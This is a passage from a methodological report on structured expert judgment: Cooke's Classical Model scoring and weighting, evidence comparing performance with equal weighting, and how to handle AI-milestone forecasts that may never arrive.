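It is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they diverge. An empty range contributes nothing to the sum. If the true answers fall independently and with the expected probabilities, 2*N* times this quantity roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how large such mismatches get by luck. The statistical accuracy score is the chance of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed:

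$$C = P\big(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\, I(s,p)\big).$$

This is a p-value, and the method takes its name from the analogy with classical hypothesis testing. Cooke uses it as a score, though, and doesn't reject experts for falling below a conventional threshold. A score near zero means the expert's probabilities are very unlikely to be right.

Suppose that three fictional experts, G, H and J, answer ten seed questions.

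| Expert | True answers in each range | 2*N* × relative entropy | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| H | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| J | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 27.25 | 0.000005 |

G's relative entropy is 0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044, and multiplying it by 20 gives 0.89. J's 90% ranges contained only two of the ten true answers, so G's score is about 160,000 times J's.

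G has the best possible result on ten questions, because a perfect match would require half an answer in each outer range. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, note that it takes at least 20 seeds to reach a score of 1. They also plotted the scores of 322 experts from studies before 2006, and 73% were below 0.05, so experts in real studies are often closer to J than to G.

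The score is much better at detecting gross failures than at ranking decent experts. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give identical answers to ten seed questions, except that one of them states four medians that turn out to be exactly right. The method counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the range below it, so this expert's counts are 1, 6, 2, 1 and the score is 0.39, compared with 0.83 for the other. They advise treating all scores above about 0.05 as equally good. But the weight formula multiplies by the score itself, so the expert with four perfect medians would get about half the other's weight.

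Chance also matters a good deal with so few questions. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) simulated an overconfident expert whose 90% ranges catch the truth only 60% of the time, the rate that produces H's counts on average. This expert outscored a perfectly calibrated one 14% of the time on ten seeds and 24% of the time on five. The critics Bolger and Rowe, cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020), estimated that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration. Cooke replies that experts usually differ by far more than that, as the 322 scores suggest.

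Overly wide ranges do little harm to the accuracy score. An expert whose 90% ranges are so wide that they contain all ten true answers, with five on each side of the medians, still scores 0.55. The Classical Model therefore needs a second score that is higher for narrower ranges.

### From information scores to weights

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat background. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, then usually extends it by 10% at each end. If $r_k$ is the share of this background interval that an expert's *k*th range takes up, the score for one question is

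$$\text{Inf} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k},$$

and the expert's overall information score is the average over the seed questions. The formula assumes that the expert's probability is spread evenly within each range, since the expert said nothing more specific.

Hanea and Nane give examples for a percentage between 0 and 100. Quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14, so halving the width roughly doubles the score here. The score also depends on how the probability is spread within the range. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, despite the greater width, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

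An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided that the accuracy score reaches a cut-off α:

$$w_i \propto C_i \times \text{Inf}_i \times \mathbf{1}[C_i \ge \alpha].$$

The last term is 1 if the expert passes the cut-off and 0 otherwise. The analyst rescales the weights to add up to 1 and combines the experts' distributions on the real questions in a linear pool, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i f_i(x)$. Equal weighting uses the same formula with all the $w_i$ equal.

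Suppose G, H and J have information scores of 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8, and that the cut-off is low enough to include all three.

| Expert | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 80.4% |
| H | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 19.6% |
| J | 0.000005 | 1.8 | 0.000009 | 0.0015% |

J has by far the narrowest ranges but almost no influence. To match G's influence, J would need an information score of about 95,000, and each halving of J's ranges adds only about 0.6 to that score. In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2022) writes that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude. He chose the information measure partly for this reason, so that it would separate experts of similar accuracy but never make up for poor accuracy.

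If experts G, H and J put the chance of an event at 30%, 70% and 95%, equal weighting gives 65% and the Classical Model gives 38%.

In a common variant called item weights, the analyst uses each expert's information score on the question at hand instead of their average over the seed questions. Experts can then lower their own influence on a question they know little about by giving wider ranges. This works only if they can tell which questions those are, and Cooke thinks item weights improve as experts get more training in probability.

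### Why one or two experts often get all the weight

Scoring theory requires a positive cut-off but doesn't determine its value. Cooke writes that an analyst can use a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, choose a value low enough to include every expert, or find one by optimisation.

To optimise the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's accuracy score as the cut-off, pools the experts who pass, and scores that pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then uses the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of accuracy and information. According to Cooke, this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

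In the fictional panel, for example, G alone has an accuracy score times information score of 0.50. A mixture of distributions can't be more concentrated than the weighted average of its parts, so the pool of G and H has an information score of at most 0.72. To beat G alone, the pool would need an accuracy score of at least 0.69, which takes nearly perfect counts on ten seed questions. H therefore probably gets zero weight, although its accuracy score of 0.10 passes the usual 5% test and two of the ten answers falling in each outer range could easily be bad luck.

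Cooke (2008) recalls in *Response to discussants* that the idea of optimising came from the statistician Simon French. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these studies, prefers a cut-off low enough to give every expert some weight. Cooke accepts that this has worked well in practice but thinks it fits poorly with the scoring theory.

Optimised weights can also change a lot when one seed question is removed. Cooke's 2013 paper includes a study of atmospheric dispersion with eight experts and 23 seeds, in which two experts held 77% and 23% of the weight. When he removed the seeds one at a time and recalculated, the first expert's share ranged from 41% to 100% and the second's from 0% to 59%. In nine of the 23 cases, an expert who originally had no weight gained some.

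Cooke defends this by arguing that the answers of the experts who keep their weight already contain the others' knowledge. That is often plausible, and experts with zero weight still affect the result because their quantiles help set the background interval. In a study of ice sheets and sea level that Hanea and Nane describe, two experts held all the weight. Removing either of them barely mattered, but removing a third, who had zero weight, cut the pool's accuracy score from 0.7 to 0.3.

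In their other, less reassuring example, three experts in a defence study tied for the best possible score on 13 seeds, but the optimised pool of all three did worse than any one of them. Removing one of the three brought the pool's performance back up. Hanea and Nane suspect that the pattern of correlations between the experts' answers caused the drop, but they don't know which patterns have this effect.

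An analyst could instead search directly for whichever weights give the pool the best score. Cooke tried this on real data and found that the weights generally didn't reflect how well individual experts had done. He also worried that this method would encourage experts to tilt their answers to influence the result.

### Does the score reward honest answers?

Experts who know how the scoring works may be tempted to misstate their beliefs to get more weight. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an expert can get the best expected score only by stating what they believe. The Brier score is strictly proper for each question, so adding up Brier scores is a natural candidate for setting weights.

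Cooke thinks this confuses honesty with quality. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) compare two fictional forecasters who each give probabilities of rain for 1,000 days, with 100 days at 5%, 100 at 15% and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly the stated share of days in every group. For the second, it rains on 1 day in 100 whenever the forecast is below 50% and on 99 days in 100 whenever it is above. On the paper's doubled version of the Brier score, where lower is better, the first forecaster scores 0.34 and the second scores 0.18.

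Nane and Cooke conclude that the Brier score can favour a forecaster whose probabilities are badly wrong. Their example is less one-sided than they suggest, since anyone who noticed the pattern could correct the second forecaster's numbers and predict the weather almost perfectly. But a linear pool uses each expert's probabilities without correcting them, so the first forecaster is safer there.

The Classical Model scores the whole set of answers at once. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) proves that with a positive cut-off the score is strictly proper in the long run. As the number of seeds grows, the expected score tends to zero for an expert whose stated quantiles don't match their beliefs, and stays positive for one whose quantiles do. The proof assumes that the expert regards the seeds as independent and gives each one the same set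 of probabilities of falling in the four ranges.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weighting gives experts a reason to report honestly "for each variable". It doesn't, and the formulas allow a trick that shows how far the problem goes. Take an expert who knows almost nothing about ten seed questions:

- On one question, the expert states three absurdly high quantiles, so the truth is certain to fall below them all. On another, the three quantiles are absurdly low.
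- On four questions, the 5% quantile is absurdly low and the other two are absurdly high, so the truth falls in the second range.
- On the last four, the 5% and 50% quantiles are absurdly low and the 95% quantile is absurdly high, so the truth falls in the third.

The counts are 1, 4, 4, 1, so the expert is certain to get the top score of 0.83 without giving one honest answer. Setting the neighbouring absurd quantiles close together would also produce a good information score. Cooke's proof doesn't rule this out, because the expert knows which range each answer will fall in, which violates the assumption of equal chances.

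In his reply to Clemen, Cooke said that he had nothing to add to the theory and that rewarding individual answers and getting an accurate, informative combination are quite different goals. He also gave a version of the rain example. He didn't claim that the score rewards honesty question by question. This is a reasonable defence of the goal he chose, but it leaves experts some room to manipulate their scores.

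In practice, experts have less room to manipulate their scores than the formulas suggest. A facilitator who goes through the answers with each expert would ask about absurd quantiles, and the study records the experts' reasons. Giving absurd quantiles on the real questions would also ruin the expert's answers to them, so the trick helps only if the expert can tell which questions are seeds. Hanea and Nane note that experts will recognise some seeds about the past, but may not recognise seeds about the near future. An analyst worried about manipulation can therefore use forecasts as seeds and mix them in with the real questions.

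### What a good seed question requires

The method relies on the assumption that experts who do well on the seeds will do well on the real questions. Hanea and Nane rank seeds by how well they support this assumption. The best seeds are predictions on the same subject as the real questions, with answers that become known soon after the study. Their example is a panel meeting in November 2019 to forecast the share of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030. The seeds are questions about the shares for 2015 to 2018, which the World Health Organization will publish in a report that December.

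Questions about the past in the same subject, or predictions in a neighbouring subject, are the next best and the most common in practice. Analysts often take these questions from confidential or unpublished reports. Questions about the past in a neighbouring subject are a last resort.

Hanea and Nane also want seed questions to have exactly the same format as the real questions, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how strongly quantities depend on each other.

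This takes a lot of work. One or two specialists have to help write the seeds, and they can't then join the panel because they know the answers. The analyst has to keep the answers out of the background reading and should test the whole questionnaire on a couple of experts first. Sessions range from individual interviews to workshops lasting half a day to three days, and experts without statistical training need practice questions before they start. If the answers to the seeds already exist, a facilitator has to sit with each expert, in person or by video, while they answer.

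Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds. Hanea and Nane now advise at least 15 for a study with up to 35 real questions and a workshop of a day or more, though they base this on experience and not on any test of how tired experts get. Each extra seed takes up time for every expert on the panel. The 58 studies from 2006 to 2021 that Cooke lists used 615 experts and 693 seeds in total, or about 11 experts and 12 seeds per study. The next section examines whether the weighted pools have performed well enough to justify this effort.

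### Scoring experts who think AI may never arrive

Cooke designed the method for quantities that certainly have a finite value, such as a concentration or a wind speed, but an AI milestone may never arrive. Finite dates also cause trouble if they are far enough away, as the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts of Automated Coder show.

Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland gave 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, so the expected shares become 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. With a background interval from August 2026 to early 2075, the usual 10% extension beyond Lifland's 90% date, their information scores are 2.1, 0.96 and 0.70. If all three were equally accurate on seed questions, item weights would give Kokotajlo three times Lifland's weight on this question just for being more confident.

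Suppose a fourth forecaster joins and puts the 90% quantile at 2500. The background interval widens by centuries, and the three scores rise to 4.2, 3.0 and 2.6. Kokotajlo's weight falls to 1.6 times Lifland's, though neither of them has changed a forecast. An even later date from the fourth forecaster would bring the other three's weights closer to equal.

An expert who gives more than a 5% chance that the milestone never arrives has no finite 95% quantile. The background interval then has no end, so a flat distribution over it doesn't exist and the information score is undefined for the whole panel. This is common, since the median LEAP expert gives a 20% chance of no AGI before 2100, and some of that presumably means never. The same problem affects any seed question that asks for the date of something that might not happen.

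When an expert puts some probability on "never", the ordinary weights still work if every seed question has a finite answer, because they depend only on those questions. The linear pool also works. An expert who puts 20% on "never" has a cumulative curve that levels off at 80%, and the analyst can average it with the others year by year. The item weights don't work, and neither does the standard elicitation format, which requires three finite, increasing numbers.

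One way around this is to ask experts for the probability of arrival by fixed years, such as 2030, 2040 and 2060. An expert who would answer "never" can then give a low probability for every year. The Classical Model has a version for yes-or-no questions, but Hanea and Nane report that analysts have hardly used it, that the standard software doesn't include it, and that it needs many more seeds for reliable scores. They also advise against mixing the two types of question in one study, so all the seeds would have to be yes-or-no questions too. Changing the format could also change the answers, as it did in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

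The other way is to split the question, as LEAP did, into whether the milestone will arrive before 2100 and, if so, when. The second part has finite quantiles and a natural background interval that ends in 2100, so the usual formulas work. The analyst should multiply each expert's two answers before pooling. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2100 and, given arrival, an 80% chance that it comes by 2040, while another gives 30% and 20%. Their chances of arrival by 2040 are 72% and 6%, which average to 39% with equal weights. Averaging the two parts separately and then multiplying gives only 60% × 50% = 30%, because it ignores that the expert who thinks arrival is more likely also expects it sooner.

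Splitting the question still leaves the "whether" part untested. Seed questions that ask for quantiles test how well an expert judges sizes and dates. Estimating the chance that something never happens is a different kind of judgement, so Hanea and Nane's warning about skills that don't carry over applies directly.

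## Has calibration weighting beaten equal weighting in engineering and environmental studies?

Analysts have compared performance weighting with equal weighting on the seed questions of more than 90 expert panels. Performance weighting usually scores better, by a wide margin on the questions that set the weights and by a smaller one on questions held back for testing. Its advantage comes from narrower distributions, but on held-back questions its probabilities are somewhat less accurate than those of an equal-weight pool. Almost nobody has compared the two methods on the quantities the panels were convened to estimate.

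### The Delft database

In 2008 Cooke and Louis Goossens published the data from 45 commissioned Classical Model studies, a collection known as the TU Delft database. The panels had between 4 and 77 experts and between 5 and 55 seed questions. Anyone can use these data to combine the experts differently and score the result.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, added 33 studies done between 2006 and March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. These studies were better funded, better documented and more alike in design than the earlier ones. Their subjects included flight-crew error, underground gas pipes, volcanic eruptions, sheep disease and grants for children's health.

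For each panel, Colson and Cooke computed the combined score (accuracy times information) of the performance-weighted and equal-weighted pools. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weighting won in 32 of 33 studies, and its score was on average 3.4 times that of equal weighting. (Averages of ratios in this literature are geometric means, so ratios of 2 and ½ cancel out.) In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) counted 76 wins in 78 studies across the old and new collections.

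This result is weak evidence, because the analyst tunes the cut-off on those same questions, while equal weighting has nothing to tune. Performance weighting's one loss shows how noisy the scores are. It came in a panel on health-insurance grants in Nebraska, where no expert's accuracy score was above 0.03, so the weighted pool was inaccurate and equal weighting won easily. But when Colson and Cooke tested the same panel on held-back questions, performance weighting did better.

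### Testing the weights on held-back questions

Cross-validation gives a fairer comparison. The analyst uses some of the seed questions, called the training set, to set the experts' weights, then scores both pools on the rest. With ten seed questions and a training set of eight, there are 45 ways to choose the two test questions, and the analyst averages the scores over all of them.

A small training set gives erratic weights, but a small test set makes it hard to tell accurate pools from inaccurate ones. Colson and Cooke trained on 80% of the seed questions because the resulting weights resemble those the full study would use.

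With that split, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, and its average score was 1.44 times as high. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be about one in a thousand. With half the seed questions used for training, performance weighting won in 22 studies and the average ratio was 1.28.

Eight of the 33 panels were similar studies that judged grants for children's health, and performance weighting won all eight. About 15 panels dealt with engineering, natural hazards or the environment, though another analyst might classify a few of them differently. Performance weighting won 10 of these 15, and it would win at least that many by luck 15% of the time. But its wins were much larger than its losses. The average ratio for the 15 panels was 1.54, and the worst was 0.79.

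*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. According to the paper's appendix, *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, only 140 of the 530 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05. Most panels still had one or two experts above that score.

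Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies, again with 80% of the seed questions used for training, and the average ratio rose to 1.63. If the earlier results did not change, it won all 16 of the added studies. Four of these were about volcanoes or ice sheets, which would bring the total for engineering and the environment to 14 wins in 19 studies. If each method were equally likely to win, the probability of at least 14 wins would be about 3%.

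The gain depended mainly on how accurate the best expert was. The average ratio was 2.1 in studies where the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.5 and 1.2 in the others. The numbers of experts and seed questions mattered less.

### Narrower ranges that miss more often

On the held-back questions, performance weighting was less accurate than equal weighting, with an average accuracy score of 0.43 against 0.54. Its whole gain came from information, which was about twice as high, enough to make its 90% ranges roughly half as wide. Cooke and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy modest, since a perfectly accurate pool would score about 0.5 on average.

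But a test on two questions can hardly detect inaccuracy. On ten questions, a pool whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time would typically get the same counts as the fictional expert H, who scored 0.10. On two questions, its average score would be about 0.33, against 0.56 for a pool whose probabilities are exactly right. If the overconfident pool also has twice the information, its combined score is higher than the accurate pool's, at 0.65 against 0.56 (with the accurate pool's information score set at 1).

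A small test set can change the ratio of the two methods' scores, although Colson and Cooke argue that it weakens the test equally for both and so doesn't affect the ratio. In the example, as the test set shrinks, the accuracy scores move closer together while the information scores stay as far apart as before, which shifts the ratio in favor of the narrower pool.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what 0.54 and 0.43 mean. If every test set had two questions and the pools' only fault was ranges of the wrong width, equal weighting's 90% ranges would contain about 88% of the true answers and performance weighting's about 75%. The performance-weighted ranges would be half as wide but would miss about one time in four instead of one time in eight. That might be a good tradeoff for a cost estimate, but it is a worse one for a planner who mainly wants to know how early or how late something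 could happen.

An older test, with more questions for both setting and testing the weights, gave better results for performance weighting. In 2008 Cooke took the 13 usable studies with at least 16 seed questions and split each study's questions into halves. He set the weights on one half and scored the pools on the other, then swapped the halves. Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 20 of the 26 runs. Its accuracy score was higher in 13 runs, lower in 7 and tied in 6, so its advantage did not come only from narrower distributions.

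Performance weighting scored poorly even in some of its 20 wins. In both runs of one study, the two pools had accuracy scores of 0.001 or less, and performance weighting won very narrowly. In its worst loss, the performance-weighted pool had an accuracy score of 0.0001, compared with 0.11 for the equal-weight pool.

### Clemen's leave-one-out test

Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the method's advantage would hold on new questions. In his 2008 comment on the Classical Model, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights without it, and used the resulting pool to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of the 14 studies, which could easily have happened by chance. Cooke checked half of Clemen's results and got the same numbers.

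Cooke replied that the test is biased. Each time Clemen removed a question, the scores of the experts who had done badly on it rose, so the new weights favoured the people who were wrong about the question the pool had to predict.

Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. A pool weights them by how probable their forecasts made the results, so after equal numbers of heads and tails it gives heads 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining results are four times as probable under the first expert's forecast as under the second's. The weights change to 80% and 20%, and the pool gives heads 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The missing tail therefore gets a probability of 32% instead of 50%. Over ten tosses, this makes the results look about a hundred times less probable under the pool than they should.

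The coin example exaggerates the bias, because the Classical Model doesn't weight experts in exactly this way, but the bias is real. It also affects the 80% splits, since holding back two questions shifts weight towards the experts who did worse on them. This makes performance weighting look worse than it is, but two questions are also too few to reveal much overconfidence, which makes it look better than it is. Nobody has measured which error is larger.

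Other researchers' tests gave mixed results. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng also removed one seed at a time, and found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies but none when they extended the test to 40. Colson and Cooke point out that many of Lin and Cheng's scores differ from those of Excalibur, the standard software. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the seeds in 62 studies, and performance weighting did better in 45. Colson and Cooke later corrected minor errors in Eggstaff's program and used it for their study. Cooke was therefore involved in most of the favourable evidence, although the underlying data are public.

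### Volcanoes, carp and ice sheets

The table gives seven of Colson and Cooke's results for individual panels, which show when the weights help. The last column is the weighted pool's score on held-back questions divided by the equal-weight pool's score, with 80% of the seed questions used for training.

| Panel | Experts | Seeds | Equal weights, all seeds | Performance weights, all seeds | Ratio on held-back seeds |
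|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-crew error | 5 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 7.49 |
| Eruptions on Tristan da Cunha | 18 | 17 | 0.06 | 1.24 | 2.57 |
| Asian carp in Lake Erie | 11 | 15 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 2.02 |
| Invasive species in the Great Lakes | 9 | 13 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 1.02 |
| Ice sheets and sea level, 2012 | 10 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Eruptions of Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei | 14 | 16 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
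| Surgical procedures, San Diego | 8 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

Performance weighting beat equal weighting in all seven panels when scored on the full set of seed questions, but clearly beat it in only three when scored on held-back ones. In two of those three, flight-crew error and Tristan da Cunha, a single expert got all the weight. The five flight-crew experts disagreed so widely that their equal-weight pool was almost flat, with an information score of 0.10. One of the five was both accurate and fairly precise, so any method that identified this expert would beat equal weighting. On Tristan da Cunha, a volcanic island in the South Atlantic, the best of the 18 experts had an accuracy score of 0.99 and ranges much narrower than the group's.

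The Vesuvius panel estimated the same sort of quantities, but calibration weighting could add little because the equal-weight pool already had an accuracy score of 0.52 and was nearly as informative as the weighted one.

The Lake Erie panel judged whether Asian carp, an invasive fish, could establish itself in the lake. Performance weighting scored 1.8 to 2.9 times as high as equal weighting at every training-set size from 10% to 90% of the seed questions, one of the steadiest results in the collection.

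The other Great Lakes panel shows how a good score on the full set of seeds can mislead. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the study, in which Rothlisberger and colleagues examined what invasive species that arrived by ship had cost the region. Nine experts estimated quantities that government agencies had not yet published, such as the commercial fish catch and the number of days people spent fishing in 2006. Their accuracy scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45.

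The weighted pool, which relied on two of the nine experts, scored 0.93. The equal-weight pool scored 0.044, just below the 5% threshold, and its 90% ranges were on average a third wider. The two pools' median estimates of the damage were similar. The weighted pool's advantage disappeared in cross-validation, where the ratio was 1.02.

In 2018 a team led by Jonathan Bamber asked 20 experts how much melting ice sheets will add to sea level, and published the results in 2019. The panel answered 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the experts' weights using every possible set of 13 of those questions, 560 sets in all. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one set. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1, so the choice of questions could make the panel's estimate depend entirely on that expert or not at all.

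Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method of weighting but can't validate the particular weights in one study. That is a serious limitation for an official who has to act on a single forecast. Performance weighting may beat equal weighting on average over many studies even when a slightly different set of seed questions would have given this official another expert's forecast.

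### Do some experts really judge uncertainty better?

Weights based on experts' scores would be pointless if the scores differed only because of luck or a bad day. Cooke and colleagues call this possibility the random expert hypothesis. To test it, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers to each seed question, so that each "scrambled expert" combined answers from different panel members. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels.

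Scrambling spreads the good and bad answers evenly among the experts, so if the original experts differed only by luck, the original panel should look like one of the scrambled ones, but it usually didn't. In 20 of the 49 panels, the experts' average accuracy score was higher than in 95% of the scrambled versions, which chance alone would produce in two or three panels. In a combined test over all panels, the probability of such a result would be about 3 in a trillion if experts differed only by luck. Luck may still explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the panels.

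Chance explained the highest scores better than the lowest. The more reliable finding may therefore be that some experts are consistently bad at stating their uncertainty, perhaps because they habitually give ranges that are too narrow. A rule that drops the worst experts and averages the rest would use that finding without relying on the analyst to identify the best one.

Cooke and colleagues go further, arguing that equal weighting can be as good as performance weighting only if the random expert hypothesis is true. On this view, rejecting the hypothesis means rejecting the claim that the two perform equally well. This doesn't follow, because experts can differ in lasting ways that a dozen questions are too few to measure.

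Forecasters in other fields have often found that estimated weights lose to a simple average, and a small example shows why. Suppose that two forecasters make independent, unbiased errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. If the better one gets weight *w*, the variance of the combined error is

$$V(w) = w^2 + 1.5\,(1-w)^2.$$

The best weight is 0.6, which gives a variance of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, which is only 4% higher. The analyst has to estimate the forecasters' variances from past errors, and the resulting weight beats equal weighting only if it falls between 0.5 and 0.7. With ten past errors from each forecaster, and normally distributed errors, that happens slightly less than half the time. Weights outside that range also raise the variance by more than weights inside it lower it. A weight of 0.8, for example, gives a variance of 0.70.

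The result changes if the forecasters are very unequal. If the second forecaster's variance is 10, equal weights give a combined variance of 2.75 and the best weights give 0.91. A weight estimated from ten past errors will usually put between 0.77 and 0.97 on the more accurate forecaster, which keeps the combined variance below 1.2.

Cooke's panels look more like the unequal pair. In the 33 studies, the best expert's accuracy score was on average 890,000 times the worst expert's. The score magnifies differences, but this gap is still large, and somewhat wider than the one between the fictional experts G, whose 90% ranges contained eight of ten answers, and J, whose ranges contained two. An analyst who expects a panel's members to be closer in accuracy than that has much less reason to weight them unequally.

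### Can anyone measure expertise well enough?

In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefit because it is too hard to build reliable and valid measures of what experts know about their subject. A reliable measure would give the same expert a similar score on another set of questions, and a valid one would reflect the knowledge the panel needs.

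Cooke (2015) replied in the same journal, under the same title, that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation had not used the extensive, publicly available data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe (2015) responded in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experimental evidence would determine whether unequal weighting is useful.

The shuffling test came later and partly answers the objection about reliability, since it shows that most panels contain differences between experts that chance can't explain. But the ice-sheet weights show that the scores are still too unstable to identify which experts deserve the weight in a particular study. The objection about validity remains, because seed questions measure how well experts put probabilities on quantities in their field. That depends partly on knowledge and partly on a skill at handling uncertainty that a less knowledgeable person could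 have.

The usual markers of expertise are no substitute for testing experts on seed questions. Colson and Cooke's 2018 review cites a comparison of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched their years of experience and publication records but not their performance. An analyst who rejects seed questions would therefore do better to use equal weights than to rank experts by reputation.

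### Is the method winning by its own rules?

Critics have also objected that the Classical Model is judged by the score it was built to maximise. Clemen proposed another measure, the distance between each pool's median and the true answer, which the model doesn't reward.

Cooke reported in 2008 that a test of medians some years earlier had found no significant difference between performance and equal weighting. In Eggstaff's larger study, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions of held-back answers. All of these predictions came from the same 62 panels, so they are far from independent.

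Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi compared medians across their 49 studies. The simplest method, averaging the experts' medians, had errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times as large as those of the equal-weight linear pool. So the equal-weight pool's errors were only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for whole distributions and pooling them, which requires no seed questions. The 13% probably overstates the advantage of performance weighting, because the medians were computed on the same questions that set the weights.

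One of their examples shows why pooling distributions helps. Analysts asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. A few high guesses pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, while the medians of both pools were quite close to 200.

In their 2024 analysis of 6,761 forecasts, Nane and Cooke found that accuracy scores were only weakly related to how far the medians were from the truth. Question difficulty also explained more of the variation in scores than who the experts were. Nane and Cooke then tried weights based on the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a whole distribution lies from the true value. These weights were competitive with those of Cooke's Classical Model on both accuracy and median error. The case for testing experts therefore doesn't depend on Cooke's formula,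 and neither formula is clearly better.

### No guarantee on the Great Barrier Reef

Ecologists rarely have the money for interviews and workshops, so Hemming and colleagues tested the method using a cheaper study conducted by email. In it, 58 volunteers, randomly divided into eight groups, answered 13 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a particular reef would find. Participants saw and discussed their group's first answers before giving their final estimates. The correct answers later came from monitoring data.

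Twenty-three participants (40%) had accuracy scores above 0.05, compared with 26% of the experts in Cooke's 49 studies. The scores were very sensitive to single answers. The best participant scored 0.53 instead of 0.93, the maximum with 13 questions, because one more answer than expected fell outside the ranges.

Hemming and colleagues then pooled each group's answers in six ways. The median combined score across the eight groups was 0.14 for quantile averaging and 0.41 for an equal-weight linear pool. Performance weighting with an optimised cut-off showed some sign of doing better still. They concluded that performance weights can improve a pool but that the improvement can't be guaranteed in advance, and they left decision-makers to judge whether the extra work is worthwhile.

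The kind of equal weighting that performed better also did better in Cooke's comparison of the two, and an analyst can use it without seed questions.

### The answers that nobody checks

Analysts scored the pools on seed questions in all of these comparisons. Organisations commission expert panels because data on the target quantities are missing, and Colson and Cooke acknowledge that the forecasts can seldom be compared with outcomes. Cross-validation shows that experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others, which the same analysts wrote in the same format and often about similar periods. It doesn't show that those experts do better on the target quantities.

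Some evidence suggests that skill at estimation doesn't automatically carry over from one subject to another. Early work by Cooke and colleagues, cited in Colson and Cooke's 2018 review, found that experts did no better than other people on general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, and that their scores on these questions didn't predict how well they judged quantities in their own field. No one has established how closely a seed question has to resemble the target question.

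The Great Lakes study allows a rare test of its weights, because its nine experts predicted the same quantities for 2025 as for 2006. Anyone with the 2025 catch data can now check whether the two experts who got all the weight did better than the other seven. Most of the 41 target questions cannot be tested, because they asked what the lakes would have been like if those species had never arrived.

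## What do Delphi rounds and structured discussion add?

Equal weighting and performance weighting both combine answers that experts give on their own. If an expert has misread the question, or hasn't heard of a result that a colleague knows, a weighting formula can at best reduce that expert's influence. Delphi studies and structured discussions let experts correct their answers before anyone combines them.

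### How a Delphi study works

A facilitator who wanted a panel's date for an AI milestone would go through these steps:

1. The facilitator recruits a panel and sends every expert the same background material and questions.
2. Each expert answers alone and writes down the reasons.
3. The facilitator summarises the answers without names, usually giving the median, the range that covers the middle half of the answers, and the main arguments for earlier and later dates.
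4. Each expert reads the summary and keeps or changes their answer. In many studies, anyone outside the middle half has to explain why.
5. The facilitator repeats the summary and the revision until a stopping rule applies, then takes the median or mean of the final answers.

Some facilitators fix the number of rounds in advance. Others stop when the answers hardly change from one round to the next, or when the spread falls below a threshold. The spread threshold is the riskiest rule because the panel can't finish until it agrees, which gives the facilitator a reason to press outliers to change their answers.

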